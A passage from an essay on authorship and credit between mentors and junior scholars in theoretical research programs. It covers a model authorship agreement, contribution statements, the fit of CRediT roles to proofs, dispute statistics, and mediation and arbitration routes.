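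If another team publishes a result first, that can also change who should be an author. Suppose the mentor contributed only a private conjecture, and another team publishes the same statement with a proof. If the scholar has a different proof, it may still be worth a paper, but everything new in that paper would be the scholar's work.

### A model agreement

This version is for the invented pair, Abbott and Novak. The periods in it are suggestions.

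> 1. Before the project began, Abbott wrote the attached two pages, which contain the definitions and Conjecture 1.
> 2. Anyone who supplies a definition, statement or proof idea that the paper uses may be an author. We will acknowledge other help.
> 3. We will list authors alphabetically, say so on the first page, and include a contribution statement.
> 4. Novak will write the first draft, and Abbott will reply within three weeks. If Abbott has not replied after six weeks, Novak may publish alone, using the attached pages and crediting them to Abbott.
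> 5. Novak may discuss the attached pages in applications and talks if Novak credits Abbott. For one year, Novak will ask before sharing Abbott's other unpublished ideas.
> 6. Either of us may continue this problem after the program. For six months, each of us will tell the other before starting work on it with someone new.
> 7. We will keep a dated list of who proposed and proved what, including anything an AI model supplied. We will review this agreement if the conjecture fails, a collaborator joins, a model finds the proof, Novak leaves or someone else publishes first.
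> 8. If we disagree, we will talk, then ask [mediator] to help for two weeks, then accept [arbitrator]'s decision. Neither of us will publish the disputed paper in the meantime.

The attachment matters more than any single clause. It records a private conjecture in a dated document, so nobody has to reconstruct later what the mentor already had. Clause 4 gives Abbott's consent in advance, so Novak would still have it if Abbott stopped replying.

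### Would an agreement spoil the collaboration?

Many researchers would dislike signing this. Mathematicians often share half-formed ideas freely because they trust each other to be fair later, and someone who has to log every suggestion may make fewer. In its guidelines, Levenstein Lab also questions the usual advice to discuss authorship at the start, because projects grow and change. Smith and colleagues (2020), whose study is listed in UKRIO's annotated bibliography *Authorship*, found that researchers fear discussing authorship and often avoid it, which can strain a team.

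Avoiding the subject also has drawbacks. *Authors Without Borders* (Bird, Hosseini and Plemmons, 2023) cites a large international survey in which 63% of respondents gave several reasons for disagreements, including unclear criteria and a lack of discussion within the team. Trust also works best when both people can lose an argument without much harm. A mentor who misremembers a call loses little, but the scholar may lose the only evidence of what they can do.

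An agreement doesn't have to be legally binding. Victoria University of Wellington's *Authorship Memorandum of Understanding* states that it isn't, and that it serves only to plan and record decisions. The model above sets the rules for dividing credit but doesn't assign shares until there is credit to divide. Levenstein Lab, despite its doubts about early discussions, also tells people to talk again if someone's role grows or shrinks significantly.

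A written agreement won't prevent every misunderstanding. UKRIO warns of contributors who accept a plan that doesn't make them authors but privately expect that to change. Even so, a page of rules and a dated list seem worth the awkwardness when one person depends on the other for a reference, though two established colleagues could probably do without them.

### A contribution statement for a theory paper

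The agreement stays private, so readers need a separate note. If Novak has to repair Abbott's conjecture about coin flips, for example, their paper could include this:

> We list authors alphabetically. Abbott defined the agent and conjectured, in notes from January 2027, that it never gains by flipping a coin. Novak found the counterexample in Section 2, added the condition that the surroundings can react, and proved Theorem 1. Abbott suggested the comparison in Lemma 3. A language model drafted the proof of Lemma 4, and Novak checked and rewrote it. Novak wrote the first draft of the paper. We both revised it and checked every proof.

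The note takes fewer than a hundred words and doesn't rank the contributions by value. If the mentor and scholar can't tell who had an idea, they can write "we jointly found" for that step and still be specific about the rest.

### Can CRediT describe a theorem?

Many journals instead ask authors to use CRediT, the standard list of 14 roles that Neuromatch recommends. Authors assign each person as many roles as apply. In *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) report that 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024 with full text on the Dimensions database used it. It is most common in engineering, biology, medicine and chemistry.

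The definitions in NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* and the example tasks that Hosseini and colleagues list give roughly this result for a theory paper:

| Work on the theorem | Closest role |
|---|---|
| Posing the informal problem | Conceptualization |
| Writing the definitions | Conceptualization or Methodology |
| Stating the conjecture | Conceptualization |
| Adding a missing condition | Conceptualization |
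| Finding the proof | Formal analysis |
| Searching the literature | Investigation |
| Checking the proof | Validation |
| Writing a computer-checked version | Software or Validation |
| Guiding the scholar | Supervision |
| Drafting and revising the paper | The two Writing roles |

These rows use nine of the 14 roles. Funding acquisition, Project administration and Visualization can apply to a theory paper as easily as to any other. Data curation and Resources will usually be empty.

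The proof doesn't fit CRediT's Formal analysis role well, because CRediT defines that role as applying formal techniques to "study data", and a theorem has none. Authors could ignore those words and credit Abbott with Conceptualization for the conjecture and Novak with Formal analysis for the proof, which appears to separate their contributions.

But readers can't tell from the labels what each person did. Conceptualization covers both a precise conjecture and a vague suggestion that somebody look into coin flips, and because its definition begins with the word "ideas", it could also cover the key idea in a proof. Formal analysis covers both a difficult proof and a routine calculation. In the coin example, Abbott and Novak would both be listed under Conceptualization, and nobody could tell from the list that Abbott's statement was false until Novak repaired it.

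Authors can mark a CRediT role as "lead", "equal" or "supporting", which shows roughly how much each person contributed but not what they did. A role for proofs would help, but it is unlikely to be added soon. Hosseini and colleagues, some of whom help run CRediT, write that revising the roles would take coordination and resources that aren't currently available.

NIH investigators give people in a dispute a CRediT spreadsheet and a better tool, a list of the paper's figures, and ask who contributed to each figure and, if necessary, when. A theory team could do the same with its definitions, lemmas and theorems, with one column for who stated each and another for who proved it. This is the dated list in the model agreement, which the contribution statement summarizes. If a journal requires CRediT, the authors can fill in the form and print the statement as well.

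### How common are disputes, and who loses them?

*A Systematic Review of Research on the Meaning, Ethics and Practices* (Marušić, Bošnjak and Jerončić, 2011) combined 14 surveys and found that 29% of researchers reported misuse of authorship, either in their own experience or in other people's (95% confidence interval 24% to 35%). The figure was 55% in four studies from France, South Africa, India and Bangladesh, and 23% in those from the United States, the United Kingdom and international journals.

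Newer surveys give higher numbers. In *Misconduct and Misbehavior Related to Authorship Disagreements in Collaborative Science*, 46.6% of 6,673 researchers reported disagreements about whom to name as an author. Partin and Hosseini cite a 2020 Wellcome Trust survey in which 40% of 4,267 researchers had experienced problems with others taking credit for their work. The surveys measured different things, so the numbers don't show that disputes have become more common.

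They also say little about the risk on a single paper. Suppose that each of those 6,673 researchers had written 20 joint papers, and that every paper carried the same independent risk p of a disagreement. Then

1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.466,

which gives a p of about 3%. The true figure could be well above or below that, and none of these surveys is specific to mathematics. Most of the studies that Marušić and colleagues reviewed came from health research and the social sciences. A team of two has fewer names to argue about than a medical team, but it also has no third person who remembers what happened.

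It's less clear who loses authorship disputes. Partin and Hosseini write that junior researchers often find it difficult to object, may lack the vocabulary to make their case, and are sometimes left out of the discussion. At the NIH, the senior or corresponding author makes the final decision in the informal stage. These are good reasons to expect juniors to lose more often, but they don't show how often juniors actually lose.

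*Who deserves credit, who receives credit?* surveyed German medical doctoral students. Among students who were first authors, 25% reported violations of the rules on author order, compared with 61% of those in other positions. First authors were about twice as likely to have received information about authorship guidelines (51% against 24%). Knowing the rules may have helped them, or better-run departments may both explain the rules and follow them. Only 38 students were in other positions, and a student who has lost first place is more likely to think that somebody broke a rule.

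### Where can a scholar take a dispute?

If a mentor and scholar disagree about authorship, program staff are the closest people to ask for help. At MATS, one of the research managers could mediate. The scholar should choose someone who has no say in whether the scholar gets an extension.

Universities can go further and impose a decision. UKRIO's *Model Authorship Dispute Procedure* (2025) has three steps. First, the people involved talk informally, and the scholar may bring a trusted colleague for support. If that fails, a neutral mediator helps them seek agreement, for perhaps 30 working days. Finally, a senior person at the research organization reviews the drafts, emails and any written agreement, and makes a decision that nobody can appeal. That person has up to 10 working days for an initial review and must decide within 20 working days of receiving all the evidence. Together, the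 last two steps can take 12 weeks, which is the length of the main phase of MATS.

The NIH runs a similar process for about a dozen new conflicts a year, and roughly half the cases go to a formal decision. About 75% of all reported conflicts end within a few months, usually with the authors submitting the paper.

Many universities offer less, at least publicly. According to UKRIO's bibliography, Rasmussen and colleagues (2020) found public authorship policies at only 24% of 266 American doctoral universities. Of those policies, 62% covered disputes, usually without much detail, and 49% covered teams of faculty and students. So about 15% of the universities had a public policy that mentioned disputes. In the United Kingdom, a national agreement on research integrity treats denying someone deserved authorship as misconduct, which gives a scholar at a university there a stronger basis for a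 complaint.

Journals mostly leave authorship disputes to the authors. Faulkes (2018) reports in *Resolving authorship disputes by mediation and arbitration* that COPE recommends that authors settle disputes themselves. UKRIO also holds that publishers shouldn't decide who is an author, but it expects them to stop processing a manuscript once they learn of a dispute. After publication, a journal may attach a notice that the authorship is in doubt.

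A scholar can therefore halt a paper with one email. This gives them leverage, but they usually need the paper more than the mentor does. Retraction is worse for everyone, since the authors lose credit for a result that may be correct. Faulkes cites a study in which authorship disputes contributed to 7.4% of retractions.

A preprint may reach readers before any editor is involved. Authors can post a corrected version on arXiv or withdraw a paper, but earlier versions stay public, including any wrong byline. Whoever submits the paper should give the coauthors the paper's arXiv password, so that one person doesn't control all later corrections.

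### What if no university employs either of them?

If an independent scholar has an authorship dispute with a mentor who also works independently on grants, there is no integrity officer to collect the evidence and no employer whose decision would bind them both. A journal would have no institution to ask for an investigation. If only the mentor works at a university, the scholar can complain there, but would be asking the university to rule against its own researcher.

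UKRIO offers free, confidential advice to anyone involved in research in the United Kingdom, whoever employs them. That should include scholars at LASR Labs or in MATS's London office. However, UKRIO can't force a mentor to accept its advice.

Courts can enforce their decisions, but they are slow, expensive and rarely used for authorship disputes. Faulkes describes one case in which the judge ruled for a researcher who claimed first authorship, but found no sign that the paper was ever published.

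He prefers a system like the one for Hollywood screenwriters, whose union usually arbitrates disputes over film credits. Researchers have no such union, so he proposes independent mediation and arbitration services that journals or funders would pay for. A mentor and a scholar can do this on a small scale by naming an arbitrator in the first week, as in clause 8 of the model agreement.

The arbitrator should be able to follow the proof but should not work on the mentor's agenda or depend on either person for money. In a field as small as alignment theory, a mathematician from a neighboring subject may be the best choice. They might not know whether the theorem matters for AI, but could still use the attached notes, the dated list and successive drafts to work out who proved it.
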